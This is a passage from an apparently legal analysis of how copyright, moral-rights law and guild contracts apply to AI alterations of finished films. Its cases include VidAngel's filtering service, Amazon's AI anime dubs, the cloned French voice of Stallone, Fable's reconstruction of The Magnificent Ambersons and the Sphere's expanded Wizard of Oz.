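VidAngel claimed the exemption for a streaming service. It bought discs, broke their copy protection and stored each film online in segments, which it tagged under more than 80 categories of objectionable content. A customer nominally bought a disc for $20, had to choose at least one filter, watched the film and sold the disc back, at a net cost of about a dollar a night. Of its customers, 99.6% sold their discs back, on average within five hours. VidAngel had sent only four discs to customers. For a while, customers could meet the filter requirement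 by removing the credits.

Hurwitz held that VidAngel was not playing an authorised copy, because it streamed from the master file it had made. If starting from a lawful disc were enough, he reasoned, almost any pirate could qualify. He also rejected VidAngel's fair use defence, because omitting parts of the films had not transformed them: "Star Wars is still Star Wars, even without Princess Leia's bikini scene." Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises Inc. v. VidAngel Inc* (2019) reports that the trial court later found VidAngel liable without a trial. A jury then awarded the studios $62.4 million, but they settled in 2020 for $9.9 million.

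### Could an AI filter qualify?

An AI model that watches a film and marks the violent scenes for skipping could meet every condition, as long as the household chooses the filter and the film plays from a licensed disc or stream. It doesn't matter whether a person or a model decides where each scene begins. Such a filter could change the story. A family that skipped the hospital scene in *Raanjhanaa* would see Kundan shot but not see him die, and Eros probably could not complain under American law if the skipped part was short enough to be a limited portion.

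Software that replaces content falls outside the exemption because of Congress's definition. A filter may mute a swear word or skip a nude scene, but it may not substitute a milder word in a copy of the actor's voice or paint clothes on the actor. A generated happy ending is even further outside the exemption. Most tools would also break the rule against fixed copies by saving the new scenes in a file. A tool that generated the scenes live and discarded them would still be excluded because it adds content.

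Falling outside the exemption does not by itself make a tool illegal. Its maker could argue fair use, or argue that the tool made no new work, as the maker of the Game Genie, a device that altered video games, did with some success. Hurwitz's reasoning would be a problem for anyone who first had to break a film's copy protection. The Family Movie Act is a defence only against copyright owners, so a studio that wants to put an AI-made ending on its own film doesn't need an exemption.

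### Why the Copyright Office rejected a general right

In *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity* (2019), a study for Congress, the Copyright Office decided against proposing a general right of integrity. It thought that a "patchwork" of existing laws protected American authors reasonably well. The patchwork includes the copyright owner's control over adaptations, the Visual Artists Rights Act, the Lanham Act, state laws on privacy and publicity, and contracts. The Office thought a general right might conflict with the First Amendment and fair use, which both let people rework other people's material without permission. It also doubted that a single rule could suit industries as different as film, publishing and software.

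It did suggest narrower changes for Congress to consider, including amending the Lanham Act in response to *Dastar*, clarifying the Visual Artists Rights Act, and giving authors a claim against people who remove their names from digital copies to hide who made the work.

Supporters of moral rights argue that the American substitutes give the least protection to authors who have already sold their economic rights, the people Article 6bis was meant to protect. The copyright owner controls adaptations, so when a studio owns a film's copyright, that control protects the director against everyone except the studio. Contracts protect only authors with the bargaining power to get good terms.

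These are good objections, and the Office's argument about free speech does not fully answer them. The argument is strong when an author wants to silence a critic or a parodist, but weaker when a studio releases an altered film under the old title and credits. Roberta Rosenthal Kwall, a law professor, had already proposed a compromise in *The Soul of Creativity* (2010), in which a suitable disclaimer would generally satisfy the author's integrity claim and the altered work could stay in circulation. That would have helped Monty Python in December 1975, but it would not have satisfied Huston, who did not want anyone to see his films in colour.

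In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, meaning realistic copies of a person's face or voice. Such a law would give actors, but not directors or writers, a claim over an AI-made ending.

### What the guilds have won by contract

Hollywood directors have won through bargaining some of the rights that French directors have by law. The minimum terms in Article 7 of the DGA's *Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023) give a director an "absolute right" to prepare a director's cut without interference, but the studio does not have to release it. Each director's contract names who has final cut, the last word on the version that audiences see. The employer's decision is final in all business and creative matters, though a few powerful directors negotiate final cut for themselves.

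Several of the terms still apply after a film's release. The studio must consult the director about colouring a film, changing its shape or converting it to 3D. It may not call a version the "Director's Cut" unless the director calls it that. If it issues the cinema version and then an American DVD of a version the director has not approved, it must keep the cinema version available on DVD too. The director can ask for a notice that the running time or format has changed, but the studio only has to forward the request to whoever is showing the film.

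Under the term most useful for AI endings, a studio that wants to shoot new material and add it to the cinema version must offer the director the job, at no less than half the original daily rate. The studio must also bind any buyer of the film to this obligation, which removes a weakness in the consent clause that Aanand L. Rai proposed in India. But the rule applies only to cinema films shot while the agreement is in force, and it does not let the director veto the new material.

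Guild members ratified a new four-year agreement in June 2026. It renews the 2023 rule that a person must do the guild's work and, according to the DGA (2026), establishes "Director's control over AI-generated footage". DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a guide for television directors, explains the principle as "footage is footage", meaning that using AI or any other technology does not weaken a director's existing rights. If the same principle applied to cinema films, a studio probably could not argue that it owes the director no offer because it generated a new ending instead of shooting one. But the principle would not turn a right to an offer or to consultation into a right to refuse.

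The guild depends on the studios to act against outsiders. Its president, Christopher Nolan, told the Hollywood Insiders podcast that he leaves it to the studios to protect films from AI recreations because guild members rarely own the copyright. *Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations* reports that he was pleased that the end credits of his film *The Odyssey* forbid its use as training data. He was talking about AI companies that copy films, not about changes that a studio makes itself. The guild also urges studios to make the most of their copyrights because directors earn residuals, which are further payments when a film is reused. A director might therefore earn money from an AI-made ending that they hated, if it sold well.

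The writers' agreement, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, does less for finished films. According to the Writers Guild of America (WGA, 2026), it keeps the 2023 AI rules and adds one about training. A company that licenses scripts, or the productions based on them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can ask to discuss payment for the writers. Under the 2023 rules, according to DLA Piper (2023), AI cannot be a "writer" and its output is not literary material. This stops studios from using software to reduce a writer's credit. But if AI generates a new ending, the original writer may be the only person credited with the changed story, because the software cannot share the credit.

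Actors have the most detailed protection. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026) records that their union, SAG-AFTRA, approved its new agreement on 4 June 2026. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three agreements, describes rules on consent, payment and security for digital replicas, whether made during an actor's employment or independently. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026) reports that producers also need an "articulable business reason" before they scan an actor, and that they say they do not intend to cast a wholly synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value".

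SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, concedes that a producer may refuse to hire an actor who will not agree to a replica. An actor who finished the film years ago and signed nothing about replicas is in a stronger position to refuse, because the studio has no job to withhold.

### An old American film with a new ending

Suppose a studio owns a 1991 thriller in which the heroine dies. In 2026 it uses AI to generate an ending in which she survives, then rereleases the film in American cinemas with the original title and credits. The director, the writer and the actor who played the heroine object.

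The director has no copyright claim, because the studio is legally the author and may adapt its own film. The current guild rule on new footage does not cover a film shot in 1991. The director would have to find a similar term in the agreement in force then and persuade an arbitrator that a promise about shooting new footage also covers generating it. Even then, the likely remedy is money. A director whose contract gave them final cut would have a stronger case, if the clause covers later versions as well as the first release.

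The director could also object to the credit. In 1992 a federal appeals court stopped a film's makers from calling it "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man", because King had played no part in making it, but let them say it was based on his story. A director might similarly make the studio drop "a film by" from the new version, although *Dastar* has made that less certain. Other directors remove their names altogether. David Lynch took his name off an extended television version of *Dune*, which was credited to the pseudonym Alan Smithee. Mannu Bhandari got much the same result from her settlement in Delhi, and in both cases the public still got the version that Lynch or Bhandari disliked. The director would have a much better claim if the studio also released the new version in France, because of the ruling Huston's heirs won there.

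The writer probably worked for hire, and if so cannot use Monty Python's argument about the script. But studios and producers did not always draft their contracts carefully. Victor Miller wrote the film *Friday the 13th* in 1979, and in 2021 a federal appeals court held that he had written it as an independent contractor and not for hire. The ruling mattered because American authors who transferred a copyright in 1978 or later can cancel the transfer after 35 years, unless they worked for hire. A writer in Miller's position who signed in 1990 could have recovered the American rights in the script in 2025 by giving two years' notice.

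After such a cancellation, the studio may keep using the existing film but may not prepare new adaptations of the script. The studio would argue that the version with the new ending is still the same film. The writer could reply that the Copyright Office accepted coloured films as derivative works in 1987, and that saving the heroine changes the script far more than adding colour would. Courts do not seem to have decided this question. If the writer won, they could in effect veto the new ending in the United States, but that power would depend on how someone drafted a contract in 1990.

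The actor has no copyright in her performance. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected such a claim by Cindy Lee Garcia, whose lines in a short film the filmmaker had dubbed over with an insult to the prophet Muhammad. But California and many other states give people a right of publicity, which resembles the personality rights that Indian courts enforce. The studio would answer that it was only using its own character. Paramount's licensee tried a similar defence when George Wendt and John Ratzenberger sued it for putting robots that resembled their characters from the sitcom *Cheers* in airport bars. In 1997 an appeals court let the case go to trial because the rights in the characters did not automatically include the actors' likenesses.

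The generated shots of the heroine waking up resemble the actor at least as closely as those robots resembled Wendt. The actor would have a weaker case if the studio had only re-edited scenes she had performed, because courts have held that federal copyright law overrides publicity claims over a performance captured on film.

The actor's old contract may let the studio use her image by any means, including ones not yet invented. But a 2024 California law makes a clause unenforceable if it lets a digital replica do work that the actor would otherwise have done in person and does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically. The clause survives if a lawyer or a union negotiated over replicas for her. The law covers new performances by replicas from 2025 onwards, so it could defeat a clause from 1990. It would be easiest for the studio to pay her for her consent. If she accepted, the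 director could not stop the American release, and neither could the writer without first recovering the script.

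## AI dubbing: new voices and moving lips in a finished film

Film actors who become known abroad are often dubbed by someone else, and hardly any of them sue over it. Distributors treat dubbing as a routine part of selling a film in another country, and copyright law mostly does too. AI makes dubbing cheaper, but it can also change what an ordinary dub doesn't, such as an actor's lip movements. Three AI dubbing projects in 2025 were received very differently, largely because of who had agreed to them.

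### How the software dubs a film

An AI dub has up to four steps, and a company can give any of them to people instead.

1. Speech recognition turns the dialogue into text and notes who speaks and when. If the software mishears a word, the later steps repeat the mistake.
2. A language model translates the lines, often shortening them to fit the time the character has to speak. Most changes of meaning happen here.
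3. A speech model reads the translation aloud, either in a stock voice or in a clone built from recordings of a particular person. The new track replaces the original actor's vocal performance, so the emphasis and emotion now come from the model.
4. An image model works out which mouth shapes match the new sounds and redraws the lips and lower face in each frame. Only this step changes the picture.

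In ordinary dubbing, a writer looks for words that roughly fit the lips on screen. If AI redraws the mouth to match the words, the translator can stay closer to the original script, so altering the picture may help preserve the meaning.

### Amazon's AI voices for anime

Amazon began what it calls AI-aided dubbing on Prime Video in March 2025, with 12 licensed films and series in English and Latin American Spanish. It said it would use the method only on titles that "would not have been dubbed otherwise". The alternative for such titles is subtitles, so even a mediocre dub might be useful to some viewers.

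At the end of November, viewers on Amazon found English dubs marked "AI beta" on several Japanese animated titles, including the series *Banana Fish* and *Pet* and the film *No Game, No Life Zero*. Engadget's *Amazon halts AI anime dub 'beta' after widespread ridicule* described the voices as "devoid of any emotion". *Amazon Streamed AI English Dubs on Banana Fish* (Hodgkins, 2025) names seven voice actors who protested.

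*No Game, No Life Zero* did not fit Amazon's rule. The American distributor Sentai Filmworks had already made an English dub with human actors and shown it in cinemas in 2017. Amazon may not have had the rights to that version. The closing credits on Prime Video still named Sentai's English cast, although viewers were hearing a different dub.

When asked about the film, the Japanese company Kadokawa said it had not approved an AI dub "in any form". Sources at HIDIVE, Sentai's streaming service, said the service had not known about the dub in advance. Amazon removed the AI dubs of *Banana Fish* and *No Game, No Life Zero* within days. GamesRadar+'s *After more AI English anime dubs were removed from Prime Video* reports that the English dub of *Pet* had been removed by Wednesday 3 December, but Hodgkins still listed it that day, along with a Spanish AI dub of *Vinland Saga*.

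### Watch the Skies: new lips with the actors' consent

The Swedish science fiction film *UFO Sweden* (2022) opened in American cinemas on 9 May 2025 as *Watch the Skies*, dubbed into English. Engadget's *AMC Theatres will screen a Swedish movie 'visually dubbed'* reports that the original cast recorded their lines in English in a sound booth and that the AI company Flawless altered only their lips on screen. Research at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics inspired the method, and the institute's *Hollywood Discovers Saarbrücken-Based Research for the Film Industry* reports that the film played in about 100 cinemas.

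All the actors agreed to the changes to their faces, according to mxdwn. A SAG-AFTRA representative attended a screening and praised this kind of "controlled experimenting". Gizmodo's *AMC Using AI-Powered Visual Dubbing to Premiere Swedish Movie in English* explains that the release complied with union rules partly because the actors had supplied the voices themselves. The release seems not to have been disputed or withdrawn. Flawless changed the picture more than Amazon did, but the actors had a say in the new version and gave a second performance for it.

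### Armor and the voice of Alain Dorval

Alain Dorval, the French voice of Sylvester Stallone for nearly five decades, died in February 2024. When Lumiere Ventures bought the French rights to *Armor*, a new Stallone film, it had ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, recreate Dorval's voice for French audiences. The companies expected the film to reach Amazon's French service in March 2025.

Gamereactor's *Sylvester Stallone's Armor pioneers AI-driven voice dubbing* repeated a Variety report that Dorval's family supported the plan to recreate his voice. But after ElevenLabs announced the plan on 10 January, his daughter Aurore Bergé, a French government minister, replied, "I agreed to a trial. Only a trial." Guy's *When Sylvester Stallone's French dubbing artist died, AI recreated his voice* reports that she said the company was not supposed to use or publish the voice without prior approval.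 ElevenLabs deleted its post. It is unclear whether French viewers ever heard the clone in the film.

The two accounts may differ little, since a company could easily describe a family's permission for a trial as support. But the company has to build the voice clone to run a trial, and after that the family can only trust the company not to use it. Families would benefit from separate written terms for making, using and deleting a voice clone.

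### What a director can object to

Under the Berne Convention, translation is an economic right, which the copyright owner exercises by licensing dubs. If Amazon's licence did not cover making new dubs, Kadokawa could therefore complain, much as Monty Python did against ABC, that Amazon exceeded it, however good the voices were. A director usually has to argue instead that the dub distorts the film.

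A change of meaning is the easiest distortion to prove. If the software turns a character's refusal into consent, the dubbed film tells a different story. Scattered mistakes would support a weaker claim, and the distributor could correct them before a court heard the case.

Poor delivery is harder to turn into a claim. In *Prise de parole*, the Canadian court counted it against Doric Germain that nobody had mocked him over the altered extract from his novel. Many people mocked the *Banana Fish* dub, but they blamed Amazon, and the "AI beta" label made that easy. The dub probably posed the greatest risk to the reputations of Sentai's English actors, because viewers who read their names in the credits might have blamed them for the AI voices. However, Amazon had left out their performances rather than altered them, so their complaint would be about false credit, not integrity.

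Altering actors' lips to match a dub gives a director a further ground for objection, at least in France, where changing any element of a film's final version requires the director's agreement. A French director who had approved foreign-language soundtracks could still argue that this approval did not cover changes to the actors' faces. In India and the United States, a director normally has no right of integrity to assert against either the new voices or the altered lips.

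### The performer's right in France

An actor may have a better claim against AI dubbing than the director. Dubbing leaves the plot, framing and editing intact but replaces the actor's vocal performance. Some countries also give actors a moral right that directors lack, as India does in section 38B of its Copyright Act.

Article L.212-2 of the French Intellectual Property Code gives performers a right to respect for their name, their status as performers and their performance. They cannot transfer this right, but when they die it passes to their heirs, to protect the performance and the performer's memory. Unlike the Indian section, the article does not require harm to reputation.

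Daverat's *Droit de la propriété littéraire et artistique*, another French university course, describes how the courts have applied it. In 1990 a Paris court found an infringement when someone laid noises over the soundtrack of a filmed opera, somewhat as a dub does. But the court refused to order measures that would harm the rights of the film's authors. An actor who won a similar case over a dub might get damages or a notice while the film stayed in circulation.

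A 2006 ruling by the Cour de cassation would help an actor challenge a studio that relied on a broad contract. The singer Jean Ferrat objected to compilations that placed his songs beside those of other performers, some of whom he believed had behaved badly during the German occupation. The court held that the respect due to a performance forbids any alteration or distortion of it, and that the company needed Ferrat's specific permission because such compilations could alter the meaning of his performances. An actor could similarly argue that a clause allowing "foreign versions" does not permit a studio to clone her voice or redraw her mouth.

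The studio could cite some precedents too. In 2003 the Paris court of appeal ruled against the use of a film clip of the actor Lino Ventura in a Renault advertisement, partly because advertising has a different purpose from the film. A dub serves the film's purpose by letting more people see it.

Article L.212-3 may help the actor more than the moral right does. It requires a performer's written permission before the sound and image of a performance recorded with both can be used separately. Under another article, signing a film contract counts as permission to record, reproduce and show the performance, but that article does not mention separating sound from image. A dub uses the actor's face without her voice, so as Article L.212-3 is worded, she has to agree to it in writing. Many contracts presumably include this permission.

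These rights fit a cloned voice less well. Mouron (2026), in *Du doublage au clonage de voix par intelligence artificielle*, explains that a performer's right covers a recorded performance, not the voice itself. In the *Armor* plan, Dorval's clone would have spoken lines he never recorded, so there was no performance of those lines to distort. His heirs could argue that the company needed permission to copy his old dubs to build the clone. They could also rely on the article's reference to his memory. But in 2008 the Cour de cassation refused to read a wider right into the article when the son of jazz pianist Michel Petrucciani objected to recordings released after his father's death. For living actors, the French right to privacy and control of one's image and voice is a more natural basis for a claim.

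### Dubbing in the Beijing Treaty

The main international rule is Article 5 of WIPO's *Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances* (2012). It lets performers in films and television object to any distortion, mutilation or other modification of their performances that would harm their reputation, even after they have transferred their economic rights. The right must last at least as long as the economic rights, except in some countries whose law provided less when they joined.

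The countries that negotiated the treaty also adopted a statement on how to read Article 5. Under it, editing, compression, dubbing and formatting do not "in themselves" count as modifications if they happen in the normal course of exploitation and during a use the performer has authorised. Merely using new technology does not count as a modification either. The article covers only changes that are "objectively prejudicial to the performer's reputation in a substantial way".

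An actor therefore cannot object to a dub simply because a machine made it. But the statement protects dubbing only as part of an authorised use, so it would not help a service that had no permission to make the dub. The words "in themselves" also leave room for a claim against a dub that does real damage, for example by making the actor appear to say something racist. Whether the statement covers redrawn lips is uncertain. In 2012 dubbing ordinarily meant replacing the sound, and a court could reasonably treat a change to the actor's face as something else. A studio would reply that the purpose is the same and that the negotiators expected technology to change.

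### Has dubbing always altered films?

Defenders of AI dubbing can point out that distributors have long changed the original dialogue. Human dubbing replaces the whole vocal performance, and some dubs have changed far more than a modern translation model would. The 1952 German version of *Casablanca* left out the Nazis. If that was legally tolerated, it is hard to see why a faithful translation in a synthetic voice should be prohibited.

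This is a good answer to a complaint about meaning, and it also covers most of what Amazon did. The AI tracks on *Banana Fish* left the Japanese version and the images unchanged and added voices from outside the original cast. They were ordinary dubs done badly, which is why the obvious complaint came from the licensors.

The reply is that AI changes the original performance itself. In an ordinary dub, viewers can usually tell that they are hearing somebody else, because the lips don't match and many know the dubbing actor's voice from other films, so they don't blame Stallone for Dorval's delivery. If the dub clones the screen actor's own voice and matches the lips to it, viewers have no reason to think anyone else is speaking, and they will judge the actor on a reading that a machine produced.

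*Watch the Skies* suggests this is a realistic worry. Paste's *Watch the Skies Is a Heartfelt Nordic Ode to Spielbergian Sci-Fi* wondered how many viewers would know the film was originally in Swedish. Any confusion was harmless, since the actors gave the English performances themselves. A studio that combined the same lip software with cloned voices would put the actors' reputations at much greater risk, and the history of dubbing would do little to justify it. A label saying the voices are synthetic would reduce the risk, as it would for an AI-made ending, but it would not address a French actor's objection to the alteration itself.

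### Rulings and settlements over cloned voices

No court seems to have ruled on an AI dub of a finished film. The closest decisions concern other uses of voices. In July 2026 the French actor Denis Podalydès won a first ruling against an anonymous YouTuber who had used AI to imitate his voice reading texts he had not recorded (Krug 2026, *Denis Podalydès : l'acteur obtient une première victoire judiciaire*). The court ordered disclosure of the channel operator's identity (Mondaq, *France*). The order lets Podalydès pursue the operator but does not settle whether a performer's right covers a cloned voice.

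A Tokyo court went further when it ruled partly in favour of the actor Kenjiro Tsuda in his case against TikTok. According to 24matins' *Au Japon, la justice pose une limite claire aux voix clonées* (2026), the court was the first in Japan to recognise that using a clone of an actor's voice without consent can infringe his rights. A film distributor that cloned a Japanese actor's voice for a foreign dub would have to take that decision into account, but would probably argue that the actor's film contract amounted to consent.

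French dubbing actors have mostly got results by sending letters. In a 2025 reissue of three *Tomb Raider* games, the publisher used an AI version of Françoise Cadol's voice for new lines. She had voiced the heroine in French since 1996, and nobody had consulted her. Mouron reports that the publisher removed the lines after she sent a formal demand.

Eight actors took a similar approach in January 2026 against Fish Audio and VoiceDub, two American platforms that offered clones of their voices, and 17 more joined them. Del Amo (2026) reports in *El doblaje español planea actuar frente a la clonación con IA* that VoiceDub removed the clones in February and that Fish Audio later withdrew 47 voice models. Neither had paid the €20,000 that each actor demanded. The actors' lawyers argue that a voice is part of the person and is biometric data under European privacy law, and that an actor who licenses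 a performance for one film has not agreed to train a model with it. They also say an actor may withdraw consent if changes betray the spirit of the original performance. The removals do not show that a court would accept these arguments.

### Consent terms and subsidies

The contract that ended the Hollywood actors' 2023 strike normally required an actor's informed consent for a digital replica but made an exception for dubbing. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains that older agreements already permitted dubbing and that the exception preserved that permission. A studio could therefore use AI to clone an actor's voice and dub her performance into another language without asking her.

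The 2026 contract reverses the rule and gives actors a new right, but only in films that begin shooting on or after 1 July 2027, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

A studio does not need further consent to alter a scene with a replica if the result stays within what the actor originally performed, recorded or had in the script. The contract now also requires that the actor received that script by the last day she performed the scene, so dialogue written years later does not count. The studio normally stays responsible for a replica after transferring it, unless the union approves the new owner and that owner accepts the same duties in writing. This could matter for dubs because foreign distributors often order their own, as Lumiere did.

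Actors in American commercials had already won a more precise contract term. ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) says that a producer needs additional written consent to use a replica that changes a performer's mouth movements or the sound of their voice, unless the original agreement explicitly allowed it.

European actors are bargaining over similar issues. Equity, the British actors' union, said it would accept nothing less than the American standard on AI, according to Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries*. Del Amo reports that Spanish dubbing actors got studios to include clauses against AI in 2025, and that German dubbing actors are resisting Netflix's attempt to obtain their voices and performances for AI training.

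In France, the campaign against AI dubbing has reached the Assemblée nationale, where a deputy cited a petition with more than 150,000 signatures and the cloning of Dorval's voice, and asked the government to update the 1961 decree on dubbing foreign films. Since 1 November 2026 the CNC, the state film agency, has refused to subsidise AI dubbing and subtitling done without human writers and actors (Zast, 2026, *CNC : aides au doublage et sous-titrage réservées aux humains*). Distributors may still release such dubs at their own expense. The rule would probably exclude a dub like Amazon's, but one in which actors re-record their own lines, as the cast of *Watch the Skies* did, could presumably still qualify.

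## The Magnificent Ambersons and The Wizard of Oz: AI changes after the makers have died

French law let Alain Dorval's family speak for him because a performer's moral right passes to the heirs. It is harder to decide who speaks for the dead when someone alters a whole film whose director, writers and principal cast have died. Two American projects raised this problem in 2025. Fable, a start-up, set out without permission to recreate footage that a studio had cut from Orson Welles's *The Magnificent Ambersons* (1942). The Sphere, a giant domed venue in Las Vegas, showed an AI-expanded version of *The Wizard of Oz* (1939) with the permission of the studio that owns it.

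### What RKO did to Welles's film

Welles made *Ambersons* straight after *Citizen Kane*. It follows a rich Midwestern family who lose their money and standing as the car transforms their town. While Welles was in Brazil shooting a documentary at the US government's request, a test screening went badly, and the studio, RKO, decided the film was too gloomy. RKO used its contractual right to re-edit the film, cutting Welles's version from 131 minutes to 88 and adding a happy ending, as SlashFilm's *An Orson Welles Classic Is Getting Destroyed Footage Remade* recounts. An assistant director oversaw the new ending on the studio's orders, according to Criterion's *What Is and What Might Have Been*. RKO then destroyed the footage it had removed.

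In a 1982 television interview, Welles said, "They destroyed *Ambersons*, and the picture itself destroyed me." Open Culture's *The Lost Scenes of Orson Welles’ The Magnificent Ambersons* (2026) quotes the interview and explains that *Citizen Kane* escaped Ted Turner's colourising campaign because Welles's contract for that film specified a black-and-white picture. Welles died in 1985, before Turner considered colouring the film, so the contract protected it better than any American statute would have, but Welles had no such protection for the ending of *Ambersons*.

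### How Fable plans to replace the missing 43 minutes

Edward Saatchi, Fable's chief executive, announced the project in September 2025. Amazon has invested in Fable, whose Showrunner platform generates video stories. His main collaborator is the film-maker Brian Rose, who had already spent years on an animated reconstruction of the lost scenes, as Michigan Public's *An Orson Welles film was horribly edited* (2023) reported.

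Scripts, photographs and detailed notes survive from the production. The Daily Star's *AI to resurrect Orson Welles’ lost masterpiece at Venice* reports that Fable's model, FILM-1, is meant to use these records to generate the key frames of each lost shot, work out how the camera moved and rebuild the sets. For some scenes, Fable will film live actors and then use AI to give them the faces and poses of the 1942 cast, which included Joseph Cotten. The voices will combine live readings with synthetic speech.

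Fable has no rights in the film. Saatchi acknowledges that *Ambersons* belongs to Warner Bros. and RKO. He says Fable does not want to make money from the new scenes and will show them in academic and archival settings from about 2027. A non-commercial purpose would help Fable argue fair use but would not settle the question, because the film is under American copyright until the end of 2037 and the new scenes are plainly based on it. The project also advertises Fable's software. The A.V. Club's *The "Netflix Of AI" thinks it can handle lost Orson Welles film* reported that Saatchi told journalists he hoped the project would show "a positive contribution that AI can make for storytelling".

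David Reeder's company manages Welles's estate for Beatrice Welles, the director's youngest daughter. Its spokesperson told Variety that Fable was trying to get publicity from Welles's genius and had not given the family "the courtesy of a heads up". In the same statement, quoted in Al-Sibai's *Orson Welles’ Estate Disgusted by Amazon Remaking His Movie Using AI*, the spokesperson predicted "a purely mechanical exercise". The estate was not against the technology, since it had already made an AI model of Welles's voice for advertising and let a storytelling app use him as a narrator. It objected partly to the quality and partly to being left out.

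The estate has since become friendlier. Saatchi told the New Yorker's Michael Schulman in early 2026 that he should have approached the family before the announcement, and Beatrice Welles, though still sceptical, said that Fable was treating her father and the film with great respect. Melissa Galt, whose mother, Anne Baxter, played Lucy Morgan, remained opposed, telling Schulman that Baxter was a purist and would not have agreed to the project.

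In May 2026, Open Culture described the work as under way and still unauthorised. In August, La Provincia di Como's *L'AI riporta in vita i classici del cinema* (2026) still described the reconstruction in the future tense, and Fable does not seem to have released a finished version since.

### Repair or a second distortion?

The argument for Fable's reconstruction is that RKO's version is itself the distortion. RKO removed a third of Welles's film and changed its ending, and it is hard to find a clearer example of what Article 6bis forbids. Welles condemned the result for the rest of his life, and a reconstruction at least shows audiences the overall structure of the film he made.

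Restorers have done similar work without much objection in principle. In 1998 the editor Walter Murch re-cut Welles's *Touch of Evil* to follow a 58-page memo Welles had sent the studio. In 2018 another team finished Welles's incomplete *The Other Side of the Wind*. InsideHook's *Can AI Restore an Orson Welles Film?* places Fable's plan in this history but calls it the most controversial method so far. The important difference is that both earlier projects used footage Welles had shot, while Fable has to invent its footage. Nobody can now look up Welles's decisions about how long an actor paused or how the light fell as the camera moved, because a script cannot record them.

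Rose's animation carried little risk because nobody could mistake a drawing for a Welles shot. The better Fable's software works, the more likely viewers are to judge Welles on scenes he did not direct. Justice Endlaw and Judge Lumbard both described this danger. Saatchi's promise to let the world see "what was lost" is therefore misleading, however well he means it.

Which version Welles wanted is also uncertain. While in Brazil, he sent instructions for further cuts, so the 131-minute version was not necessarily his final one. Years later he told the director Peter Bogdanovich that he had hoped to shoot a new ending with the surviving actors, by then some 20 years older. He evidently thought the film could be completed without the lost footage, but his plan depended on his directing the new ending and on the actors playing the parts themselves.

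Booth Tarkington, who wrote the novel, might have disagreed. His book ends with a reconciliation at a hospital bedside, which is closer in outline to RKO's ending than to Welles's darker one, although SlashFilm says Welles's ending was in keeping with the book. Since French law counts the novelist among a film's co-authors, a Tarkington heir could argue in Paris that Fable was restoring Welles's work to the detriment of Tarkington's, though RKO's ending wasn't really Tarkington's work either.

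A reconstruction shown to students beside the 1942 cut, with every generated shot marked, would probably serve Welles's integrity more than harm it. A cinema release as "Orson Welles's *The Magnificent Ambersons*" would do the opposite. Oddly, in the United States, the companies that inherited RKO's rights can stop either version, but Welles's daughter cannot.

### What the Sphere did to The Wizard of Oz

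The Sphere's screen curves over and around the audience, covers about 160,000 square feet and has a resolution of 16,000 by 16,000 pixels. Victor Fleming's The Wizard of Oz has a nearly square picture and was shot for cinema screens a small fraction of that size. Sphere Entertainment adapted the film with Google and the effects company Magnopus, and opened the show on 28 August 2025.

Google's engineers used AI in three main ways. They trained models to add detail to the old frames, since Judy Garland's face would otherwise have been blurry when shown several storeys high. They extended the picture beyond its original edges, adding more of the farmhouse, the prairie and Oz. They also generated performances. When Miss Gulch comes to take Toto away, Uncle Henry is off screen in some of the original shots, but he would be visible in the Sphere's wider picture, so the software generated him.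 Charley Grapewin, who played Henry, died in 1956 and never acted those moments.

The producers also cut the film from 102 minutes to about 75, or by about 26%, almost the same share that ABC cut from Monty Python. They removed the Cowardly Lion's song "If I Were King of the Forest", among other material. The show added fans, shaking seats and drones dressed as flying monkeys.

Warner Bros., which acquired the film through the same MGM library through which Turner had acquired *The Asphalt Jungle*, authorised all this. For a couple of seconds during the tornado, the faces of David Zaslav, the company's chief executive at the time, and James Dolan, the Sphere's owner, replace those of two men in a rowing boat. The joke is harmless, but it is hard to argue that the 1939 film needed it to fill a bigger screen.

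Critics objected that a film's framing is a choice about where the audience looks and what it doesn't see, and that filling in what a close-up leaves out undoes that choice. Some also found the faces in the crowd scenes waxy. The producers answered that they had written no new dialogue, that the 1939 version remained easy to watch, and that its makers had themselves been enthusiastic about new technology. The show sold more than a million tickets in its first few months.

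The producers' best argument is that the original is still available, and audiences at the Sphere are unlikely to think Fleming planned the drones. Their argument that the makers would have liked the changes is much weaker, since it would excuse almost any alteration made with new equipment. The cuts are also harder to justify than the wider picture. The producers had to extend the frame to show the film there at all, but they could have shown all 102 minutes instead of 75.

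*The Wizard of Oz* has been on the National Film Registry since 1989, so the labelling rule that Congress dropped in 1992 would have required the Sphere to tell its audience that the film's makers took no part in the changes. Fable would have needed a similar label for *Ambersons*, which joined the registry in 1991.

### How long the right lasts, and who holds it

| Country | Duration of the right of integrity | Who may exercise it after death | Position for a film |
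|---|---|---|---|
| India | No stated end since 2012 | The author's legal representatives | The producer holds the right in the film; a screenwriter's representatives may defend the script |
| France | Perpetual | Heirs, or a person named in the author's will | Heirs of the director, writers and composer may each have a claim |
| United States | The artist's life for works of visual art made since June 1991, longer for some earlier ones | Normally nobody | No right at any time |

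The Indian rule works awkwardly for films. A film's author is its producer, often a company, and a company does not die or leave heirs, so it is unclear who could defend the film after the company is wound up. A director's family has no claim. A screenwriter's family has one only through the estate's legal representative, who might be an executor with little interest in the work. If no representative comes forward, the heritage argument in *Sehgal* might help protect a famous film.

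Section 38B, which gives Indian performers their moral right, does not mention legal representatives. A dead actor's family would have to persuade a court that the right survives death, and seems unlikely to succeed. In 2023 the Delhi High Court refused to let the father of the actor Sushant Singh Rajput stop a film about his son, reasoning that the actor's rights of privacy and publicity had ended with his death.

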